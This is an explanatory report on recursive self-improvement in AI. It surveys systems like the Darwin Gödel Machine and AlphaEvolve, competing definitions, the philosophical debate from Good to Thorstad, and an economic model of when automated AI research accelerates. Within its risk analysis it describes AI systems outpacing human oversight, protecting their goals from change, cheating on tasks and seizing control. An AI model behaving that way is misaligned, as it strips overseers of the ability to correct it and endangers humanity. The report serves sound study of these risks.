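# Recursive self-improvement as a threshold for existential risk from AI

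## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems do some or all of the work of building better AI systems, which can then do that work even better. The mathematician I. J. Good outlined the idea in 1965. Part of the process now happens at AI companies, where language models write much of the code used to build newer language models, though people still choose the goals.

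Many AI safety researchers regard recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a red line, meaning a capability or practice that developers must not reach or use, at least until stated safeguards exist. They fear that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it or correct its mistakes. Very capable systems might arrive before anyone knows how to align them, which means getting them to act on the goals and values people intend them to have. The researchers worry that this could pose an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

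People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a program that repairs its own tools to a machine that designs its own replacement, so whether that worry applies to a given system depends on the definition.

### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the network by repeatedly giving it examples and adjusting the weights slightly to improve its output.

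In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and it gains most of its knowledge this way. Post-training turns the resulting "base model" into something useful. Developers show it good answers, set it problems with checkable solutions and reward the behaviour they prefer. *Athanor* (2026), a paper on automating post-training, lists instruction following, reasoning, coding and alignment among the things it shapes.

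A full training run ties up many chips for a long time, so researchers first try ideas, such as a new mix of data or a different way of updating the weights, on smaller models. During training, they also evaluate saved copies of the model (checkpoints) on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored problems. Engineers then write software around the finished model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this software the harness. It includes the standing instructions, the tools the model can use, its memory and the rules for when to stop. A model that works in a loop, taking actions and reacting to the results, is called an agent.

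An AI system can do some of the work at each of these stages. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) mentions three jobs that models already do for their successors: generating training data, evaluating checkpoints and steering training runs. Models can also write the training code, edit the harness, and set up and run the small experiments.

Judgment is the harder part to hand over to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its ability to choose goals. Researchers call this ability "research taste", meaning judgment about which problems, experiments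 and results are worth pursuing.

### Four kinds of self-improvement

Writers apply the phrase "self-improvement" to at least four activities, which differ in what the AI system changes and what it leaves alone.

| What the AI system works on | Example of a change | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The software around a fixed model | A better tool for editing files | The model's weights |
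| Its own weights or training data | Writing practice problems, then training on the solutions that pass a check | The training method and the check |
| The training process | Faster code for the calculations in a training run | The plan for what model to build |
| A successor | Choosing the next model's design, data and training, and carrying it all out | Possibly only the chips |

Any of these can make a system better once, but the improvement is recursive only if the change also helps make the next one. A chatbot that rereads its draft and corrects an error has improved its answer, but the gain disappears when the conversation ends. An edit to the harness lasts, though the model's abilities still limit what the harness can do. Changes to training have a wider effect because every later model can benefit.

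Two systems published in May 2025 show how different the results can look. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a coding agent that rewrites its own harness. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

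The system began with one agent, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with a command line and a simple file editor. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive of all workable versions so far, favouring those that had scored well but produced few new versions. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new version on a set of coding problems and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

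After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were the sort a competent engineer might make. The agent gained a way to view files by line and replace specific passages, and it began making several attempts at a problem and having another model pick the best one.

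To test whether self-modification caused the gain or any automated tinkering would have done as well, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits and never benefited from them. Its progress tapered off quickly, which is decent evidence of recursion, meaning that better agents were better at producing better agents. It is weaker evidence of acceleration, since performance can climb from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds without improving any faster in the later rounds than in the early ones.

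The model's weights and the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive never changed. People had picked the benchmarks. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, works on the training process. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop in which Gemini models propose edits to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting material for further edits. A person supplies the first program and the scoring function. Google used the system on, among other things, the machinery that trains Gemini itself:

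- It found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, the basic arithmetic of neural networks. This made one important piece of training code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.
- It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of the computing power across Google's data centres.
- It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in a TPU, Google's own AI chip. Other design software caught the same saving independently at a later step.

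The 23% gain reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%, which implies that the code in question accounted for about a twentieth of that time. The goals, the scoring functions and the weights of the Gemini models doing the search all stayed as people had set them. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say it takes months for AlphaEvolve's discoveries to improve the next version of AlphaEvolve. The improvement was small compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but it was made to one of the largest training efforts in the world rather than to a small research system.

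Newer systems can change some of what these two left fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that the agent can also rewrite the procedure it uses to produce new versions of itself, although the model's weights still do not change. *SIA* (2026) updates both the harness and the weights. Other projects give an agent a whole stage of development. *AutoTrainess* (2026) presents an agent that carries out post-training from start to finish, using a library of good practice that people assembled. In *Athanor*, published in October 2026, an agent diagnoses the weaknesses of a base model, writes its own data and training programs, and decides which experiments to run. The experiments start from a pre-trained model, so the agent still does only part of the work of building a successor.

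In most of this work, the system also cannot change the definition of "better". Chen and colleagues use the term "bounded self-refinement" for improvement against a fixed, external standard, and nearly all the papers in their survey fit this description. In what they call "open-ended RSI", the system would also revise the standard or the process of improvement itself. They caution that outsiders can see the most advanced work, inside the leading companies, only as far as those companies publish it. The same limit applies to any survey of this field.

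### Why software loops turn faster than hardware loops

AlphaEvolve's results include changes to code and a change to a chip, and the code changes can be put to use much sooner. The faster matrix code took days of automated search, where engineers had previously needed months, and it ran on chips that Google already owned. The circuit edit had to wait for a future TPU. Designing a new chip often takes years, according to Novikov and colleagues, and a factory must then make it and a data centre install it. Software needs none of these steps, so once a better training method passes its tests, a company can copy it to every machine it has at almost no cost.

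AI can shorten the chip design stage. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the first paper, describes the AlphaEvolve system as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. However, faster design does not speed up manufacturing.

Algorithms have historically improved faster than hardware. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that better hardware has multiplied the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5 a year for six decades. Over the past decade, algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to reach a given level of capability, has improved about 3 times a year, and perhaps 6 times on more recent estimates. Three years at those rates would multiply the computing power a dollar buys by a little over 3 and algorithmic efficiency by at least 27. Human researchers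 produced most of this progress, so the figures are weak evidence of how fast an AI-driven loop would run. The faster progress in algorithms does explain why so much analysis concentrates on the software feedback loop, in which AI improves algorithms, data and training methods while the stock of chips stays the same.

Even this loop has slow parts. Experiments need chips, and some gains arrive only when a company trains its next model.

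### Three definitions in use

RSI still has no agreed definition. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey from October, defines it as any process in which a system helps modify itself, keeps the changes and uses the revised version from then on. Three other definitions matter more for the argument about risk.

The broadest definition of recursive self-improvement comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies the term to everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new system, and whether the gains accelerate or die out. This has the merit of treating recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree, which is how it is developing. But any company whose models help write its training code qualifies, so the label alone is very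 little evidence of danger.

Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says that no such system exists yet. This definition sets a clear end point, but it excludes a company where AI does 99% of the work and a handful of people choose the direction, even if progress there has already become very fast. This report therefore distinguishes partial RSI, where people still do some of the work, from fully autonomous RSI, where they do none.

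In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists and AI researchers Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) focus on the pace of progress rather than the label. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. A company that keeps its staff and stock of chips constant would meet this definition if its algorithms doubled in efficiency in twelve months, then again in eight, then again in five. It would not if every doubling took twelve months, although its progress would still be exponential. If each doubling took longer than the last, the feedback loop would be weakening.

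Fully autonomous RSI and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other. In a laboratory with no people, each improvement could be harder to find than the last, so that progress slows. Progress could also accelerate while a fixed number of people still set the direction. "Intelligence explosion" is a stronger term than either, and usually means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, though Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the mathematical case in which capabilities reach infinity at a finite date.

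Different definitions of RSI can give different answers for the same company. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, so by Ord's definition RSI was clearly under way there. By Anthropic's own definition it was not, because people still decided which problems to work on. The best available figure for the economists' test covers AI development in general. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, to pass the test, each one-point rise on an index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and the speed-ups that engineers report suggest about 9%. They call the calculation rough and find that the return has been rising, so a company could pass the test while people there still chose the problems.

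## The argument from self-improving AI to catastrophe

The case for treating recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a danger to humanity is a chain of separate claims. Written out, it has six premises:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Better AI systems do this research better.
3. The gains from each improvement outrun the rising difficulty of finding the next one.
4. No fixed input, such as chips, data or human judgment, holds the process back.
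5. AI abilities then grow faster than people can oversee them.
6. Systems that powerful, and not reliably aligned, could seize or destroy humanity's control over its own future.

Premises 1 to 4 concern speed. If all four are true, progress accelerates, perhaps into an intelligence explosion. Premises 5 and 6 concern danger.

The argument fails if any one of its six premises is false, and each could be false while the others are true. AI systems could become excellent researchers, but progress would still slow if the difficulty of new discoveries grew faster than the systems' abilities. Progress could accelerate and still leave inspectors enough time to do their work. An intelligence explosion could also produce systems that do what people want and cure many diseases. Refuting the argument would not show that AI is safe, because a misaligned system that took thirty years to build could still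 do enormous harm.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a recent version of the full argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, so they regard the first two premises as largely on course to come true. They are less sure of the next two, because they consider the evidence on computing power mixed and have no direct evidence on how much slow steps such as training runs would limit the pace of progress.

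For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample probably leans towards people who already cared about the question, since the team invited 182 people and recruited some participants through their published work on it. The academics interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies.

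### Good's "unquestionably"

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would "clearly" follow. He already treated the danger as a separate question from the speed. The explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

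I. J. Good's 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", made the idea of an intelligence explosion famous. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he argued that this machine could design better machines. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

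Later writers often stop quoting there, but the paragraph reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* shows that Good's sentence continues. His claim holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good used "unquestionably" for the part about speed, but he left open whether the machine would meet this condition, which concerns premise 6.

His definition does support the first two premises. A machine that beats people at every intellectual task beats them at designing machines, so it can design a better machine than people could. But the definition doesn't settle how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to build. The philosopher David Chalmers illustrates this with an example. Suppose that a 10% increase in intelligence lets a system build a successor that is only 5% more intelligent, which builds one 2.5% more intelligent,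 and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its maker and the series never ends, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

Good therefore skipped premise 3. He showed that improvement can continue, then assumed that it would be large and fast enough to call an "explosion". He also took premise 4 for granted, although someone still has to build and test whatever the machine designs.

### Chalmers fills in the missing step

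*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) was the first long treatment of the argument by a prominent academic philosopher. Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will come, AI+ will follow soon after, and AI++ soon after that, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it.

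He supports the first step partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it too. The second step depends on whether the method that produces AI is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning very probably is extendible, unlike human reproduction.

The last step requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis combines premises 2 and 3, and Good's paragraph leaves it out. In *The singularity: A reply to commentators*, his answer to 26 responses to his paper, Chalmers (2012) still regarded the thesis as the key issue.

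He offers little evidence for it. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. He admits that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. If an explosion doesn't happen, he thinks the most likely reason is that people, or the machines themselves, chose not to go ahead.

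Chalmers also noted that a system well below human level overall could start the process if it was good enough at improving itself or designing successors. He doubted in 2010 that such systems would exist, but the possibility matters more now that models with obvious weaknesses write most of the code at some AI companies. He added that an explosion in programming ability matters to the rest of the world only if other abilities, such as doing science or waging war, rise with it. A system might therefore become extraordinarily good at AI research without gaining the kinds of power that premise 6 requires.

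Chalmers let "soon after" mean "within decades" to keep his claim conservative. An increase in intelligence spread over decades might still transform the world, but it would give people many chances to notice problems and respond. Getting from his conclusion to premise 5 therefore requires adding a much shorter timescale.

### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, questioned Good's "unquestionably" by asking how much intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the question with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942.

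In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called *k*. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. The reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone had been enough to push *k* to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

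Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and uses the pile to sort views about AI into three cases:

- *Below 1*, each further gain in performance costs exponentially more computing power. A machine's investment in itself pays back less and less, and the process fizzles out.
- *Slightly above 1*, AI systems gradually take over a larger share of the world's research. Growth becomes much faster, but people have some chance to react.
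- *Well above 1, with quick returns*, an AI system reinvests its gains by rewriting its own software or taking over more computers, with no need to wait for new chip factories.

He finds the last case most plausible. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from earlier, ape-like ancestors to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence did not become exponentially harder to find along the way. Humans also invented farming, science and computers but could never use these inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could make the equivalent changes to itself.

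The reinvestment argument is stronger than the evolutionary one because it rests on a real difference between people and software. Yudkowsky himself calls his short version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". The evolutionary record covers one stretch of one lineage, and engineers improving neural networks may face quite different obstacles.

Yudkowsky also separates the speed claim from claims about what goals an AI system would have. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that most goals give a system reason to acquire resources and to protect its goals from change. He adds that human values are too complicated to capture in a simple instruction. None of these claims depends on how fast the system arose, and Yudkowsky says that a very fast takeoff could turn out well if the system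 had the right goals. In his view, speed matters because people would have little time to restrain a system with the wrong goals.

### Bostrom's ratio, with an example

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a much wider audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He expressed the speed question as a ratio:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

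Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Once the system contributes to its own improvement, optimization power rises with its intelligence, so the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes.

In this example, a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and improves itself without outside help, applying effort equal to its intelligence. Recalcitrance starts at 10, so intelligence at first grows by 0.1 a year. The table shows how long each doubling takes.

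| What happens to recalcitrance | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rises in step with intelligence | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| It stays at 10 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| It falls in proportion as intelligence rises | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

The system improves itself in every row, but its percentage growth rate rises only in the last. In that row, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and intelligence reaches infinity at the end of year ten. Mathematicians call such a point a finite-time singularity. Nothing physical can reach infinity, so the model must become inaccurate before then, though possibly only after a very large increase in intelligence.

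The top row comes from a critic, Benthall (2017), who pointed out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that if a system finds the easy improvements first, recalcitrance should rise and growth could be only linear.

Bostrom thought the last row was closer to the truth. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) reports that in Bostrom's main worked example, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold just before the end of month 18, when the curve goes to infinity. *Superintelligence* divides transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence into slow ones that take decades or centuries, moderate ones that take months or years, and fast ones that take minutes to days. Bostrom considered a slow transition unlikely. He connected the speed premises to the danger premises by arguing that, without a slow transition, one project could get so far ahead that nobody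 could stop it, and what happened next would depend on the goals of its AI system.

### Hanson: many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson debated the subject with Yudkowsky, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson holds that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, which spread between firms and build on one another. No single project contributes more than a small part, so no single AI system should be able to advance far beyond the rest of the world. Yudkowsky summarises Hanson's view in much these terms, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary.

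AlphaEvolve's results at Google fit this picture quite well, since each was a small saving and none transformed the whole enterprise.

Yudkowsky replies that the economic record comes from a world in which the innovators' brains stayed the same. Once the innovators are software, each improvement can also make them better at innovating, and the old growth rates may no longer apply. Companies also may not keep sharing their innovations. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves.

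Even if Hanson is right, his objection mostly affects the step from rapid progress to a single dominant system. Thousands of small, shared innovations could still speed up the whole industry. Hanson himself predicted that an economy run on machine intelligence might double in size every month to every year, far faster than economies grow today. People would then face many powerful, competing systems, which might be no easier to oversee than a single one.

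### Chollet: intelligence depends on its surroundings

In a 2017 essay, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence cannot be separated from its surroundings. A human brain becomes capable only with a human body, a language and a culture, and most of what people can do depends on tools and knowledge that others built before them, so a better brain in the same surroundings would gain much less than Good supposed.

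Benthall makes a similar but more precise argument. He treats intelligence as the ability to predict, and asks how a system could get better at predicting without outside help. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve its starting assumptions without evidence. Beyond that point, it needs better data or better hardware, both of which come from outside the system.

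This is a good argument against the idea that a program could become superintelligent in isolation, just by thinking. It is less effective against AI systems at a large company, which have access to data, tools and enormous numbers of chips. Yudkowsky had already dismissed a similar proof about isolated programs because a real system could earn money and rent more servers. Software also doesn't seem to be close to Benthall's ceilings, given how quickly algorithmic efficiency has been improving.

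The objection is stronger in some fields than in others. As Chan and colleagues point out, an AI agent can change AI software, run it and quickly see whether the change helped. In biology, a comparable test may take slow and expensive laboratory work. Chollet's argument therefore gives a reason to expect faster progress in AI research than in medicine or manufacturing. That would weaken premise 6 for a while, because a system that excels at AI research may still lack other abilities it would need to overpower people.

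### Thorstad: the growth assumptions lack support

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He calls this an extraordinary claim and asks for correspondingly strong evidence.

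Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A better angler doesn't change which fish remain, so Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same problem as human ones.

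He adds that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process. Eliminating nine-tenths of a program's running time makes it only ten times faster. Energy, money and the laws of physics also impose limits. Rapid growth often ends for reasons that can't be seen in the growth curve. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population data, and the curve reached infinity in 2026.

Thorstad then examines his opponents' evidence. He argues that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but designed no computers.

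Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance relies on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If computers double in capability every 18 months while effort stays constant, each doubling adds twice as much capability as the last for the same work, so recalcitrance must be falling. But keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. This seems to defeat Bostrom's example, though it concerns chips, and the software feedback loop might behave differently.

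Another of Thorstad's arguments is less convincing. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. But the chess rating scale is logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had warned that the argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, and the same is true of Thorstad's objection. It would be more useful to measure how much AI research speeds up as the systems doing it improve.

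Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the returns to research in three areas of AI. In each area, returns would be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation, if they stayed at that level and no other bottleneck appeared. The data are limited, but they are the kind of evidence that Thorstad found missing from the earlier philosophical arguments.

Thorstad thinks the case for catastrophe is harder to make without explosive growth. Society and rival projects would have more time to respond. The systems might be less powerful, so someone would have to show in detail how they could end or permanently cripple civilisation. The danger would also be more distant, and so less urgent. This last reason is somewhat weaker than when he wrote, because AI systems have since taken over so much of the coding at leading companies, but the other two still hold.

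He concludes that nobody should place substantial confidence in an explosion. One can accept that and still want precautions, since a small chance of an irreversible disaster may justify considerable effort to prevent it. Chalmers similarly wrote that even a small chance of a singularity calls for hard thought about the form it might take.

### What the threshold is supposed to be

People who describe RSI as a threshold usually have premise 5 in mind. At present, a company can train a model, test it, find that it cheats on certain tasks, and try to correct this before training the next one. The correction may be imperfect, but people have months to attempt it and can try again with the next model.

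The fear is that, past the threshold, people may no longer have this interval between one generation of AI and the next in which to correct mistakes. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a definition in which, past a certain point, improvement sustains itself and "no longer requires human intervention". Chan and colleagues add that people who take less part in AI research could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix its problems. A misaligned system might pass its faults on to its successor, or add new ones, before anyone had understood the original faults.

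On this account, the threshold depends on how fast AI progresses and how fast humans can correct it. A company that needs three months to examine a new model would cross the threshold sooner than one that needs a week, even if their AI systems were improving at the same rate. A company could also cross it during partial RSI, while people still chose the research goals but no longer had time to check the results.

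It is also unclear whether anyone would recognise the threshold in advance. Fermi calculated that his pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, so his team put in neutron-absorbing rods before adding the 57th. AI developers have no comparable calculation, and might discover that they had crossed the threshold only when it was too late to make a correction.

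## How the feedback loop works and when it speeds itself up

AI's closest equivalent to Fermi's calculation is an equation from economics that describes how researchers add to a stock of ideas. With one substitution, it gives a condition under which self-improving software speeds itself up, and a rough timetable for what follows. The condition is a precise version of premise 3, that the gains from each improvement outpace the rising difficulty of finding the next.

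### Jones's equation

In the early 1990s, many economic models implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. The economist Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted this, and proposed a model in which research becomes harder as knowledge accumulates. In the notation that most writers on AI now use, its central equation is:

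*rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)*

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when it takes half as much computation to reach a given level of capability. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The outcome depends mostly on the other two Greek letters.

λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice some of them will try the same idea or wait for each other's results, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 41%, since 2^0.5 is about 1.41.

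β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from.

The exponents λ and 1−β are elasticities, meaning each is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. With λ at 0.5, 1% more labour raises the rate of improvement by about 0.5%.

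An improvement from 1 to 2 is worth as much as one from 100 to 200, since both halve the computation a task needs. The growth rate is therefore more useful than the raw rate of improvement, and dividing both sides of the equation by A gives it:

*growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β*

Adding researchers raises the growth rate, and past progress lowers it. A company that never adds researchers must therefore slow down. With β at 2/3, each doubling of efficiency would cut its growth rate by 37%.

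To keep efficiency growing steadily, the company has to hire fast enough for L^λ to grow as fast as A^β. Each 1% increase in labour then supports about λ/β percent more efficiency. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is 1.5, a research staff growing by 10% a year would keep efficiency growing by about 15% a year. Strictly, *r* is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more *cumulative* research effort, but under steady growth cumulative and current effort rise at the same rate.

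### Replacing human labour with AI labour

Now suppose that AI systems can do all of this research as well as people can, and that the company's stock of chips stays fixed. The labour available is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, C, multiplied by their efficiency:

*L = C × A*

If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L in Jones's equation gives:

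*rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)*

Dividing by A again gives the growth rate:

*growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)*

Since C is fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. If λ is greater than β, the exponent λ−β is positive and growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If they are equal, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows down but never stops. So growth speeds up exactly when *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

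Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but to keep growth steady through the next doubling, the company needs 2^(1/*r*) times as many. If *r* is 1.5, it needs 1.59 times as many, so it has labour to spare and growth speeds up. If *r* is 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as many, so a doubled workforce isn't enough.

Ord goes through the same derivation but uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. His *r* passes 1 at the same point as the usual *r*, but elsewhere the two differ unless β is 1. For instance, when λ is 1 and β is 2/3, *r* is 1.5 by the usual definition and 1.33 by his. Ord traces the substitution back to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec, who used it decades ago to model AI labour speeding up Moore's law.

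### Two worked cases

Both cases start on the day AI takes over all the research, with efficiency tripling each year, roughly its pace over the past decade. The stock of chips is fixed, and λ is 1, which means no research effort is duplicated. The equation uses a continuous growth rate, so tripling each year corresponds to a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

In the first case β is 2/3, which makes *r* 1.5 and λ−β one third. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1/3), or 1.26, so the next doubling takes only 79% as long. The first takes 6.8 months, and the next three take 5.4, 4.3 and 3.4 months. Because the intervals shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

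*time to divergence = 1 ÷ ((λ−β) × starting growth rate) = 1 ÷ (0.333 × 1.10) = 2.7 years*

In the second case β is 1.25, which makes *r* 0.8 and λ−β −0.25. Each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. The growth rate has halved by the time efficiency has risen 16-fold, since 16^0.25 is 2. This takes about 3.6 years, after which efficiency is growing 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold. The growth rate takes another 7.3 years to halve again.

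The table shows how many times its starting value efficiency has reached in each case, with steady growth for comparison.

| Time since full automation | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 2 years | 5.8 | 9 | 52 |
| 2.5 years | 8.1 | 16 | about 1,700 |

After a year, the three columns are still closer together than estimates of past efficiency gains are, so an outside observer might not be able to tell in the first year which case applies. Eighteen months later, the outer columns differ by a factor of about 200.

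The size of *r* matters, as well as whether it is above or below 1. If β were 0.99 instead of 2/3, *r* would be 1.01 and the model would still diverge, but only after 91 years, and the growth would look exponential for decades.

The figure of 2.7 years is also less exact than it looks, because real improvements come in separate steps. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) replace the smooth curve with improvements that arrive at random moments, more often as efficiency rises. They prove that in their model growth still diverges only if *r* is above 1, but there is now a range of possible dates. Applied to the first case, their formulas give a standard deviation of a little over a month if each improvement adds 1% to efficiency. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the average time rises to 3.1 years and the standard deviation to about a year. The uncertainty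 stays in proportion to the time left, so even an observer who knew every parameter could not predict the remaining time with a smaller percentage error as the date approached.

Like Bostrom's model, this one must fail before that date. The population curve that Thorstad mentions had the same shape, and its date, Friday 13 November 2026, has passed without incident. Ord defends such models by arguing that a curve of this kind can still be the best description of a long stretch of growth, even if growth eventually levels off.

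### Full automation without acceleration

In the model, fully automating AI research is not enough to cause an explosion, though Good treated it as enough and Cunningham and colleagues note that some other people do too. Automation replaces a fixed number of people with a workforce that grows as the software improves, but it doesn't change λ or β. In the case where *r* is 0.8, the laboratory has no human researchers, and progress still slows every year.

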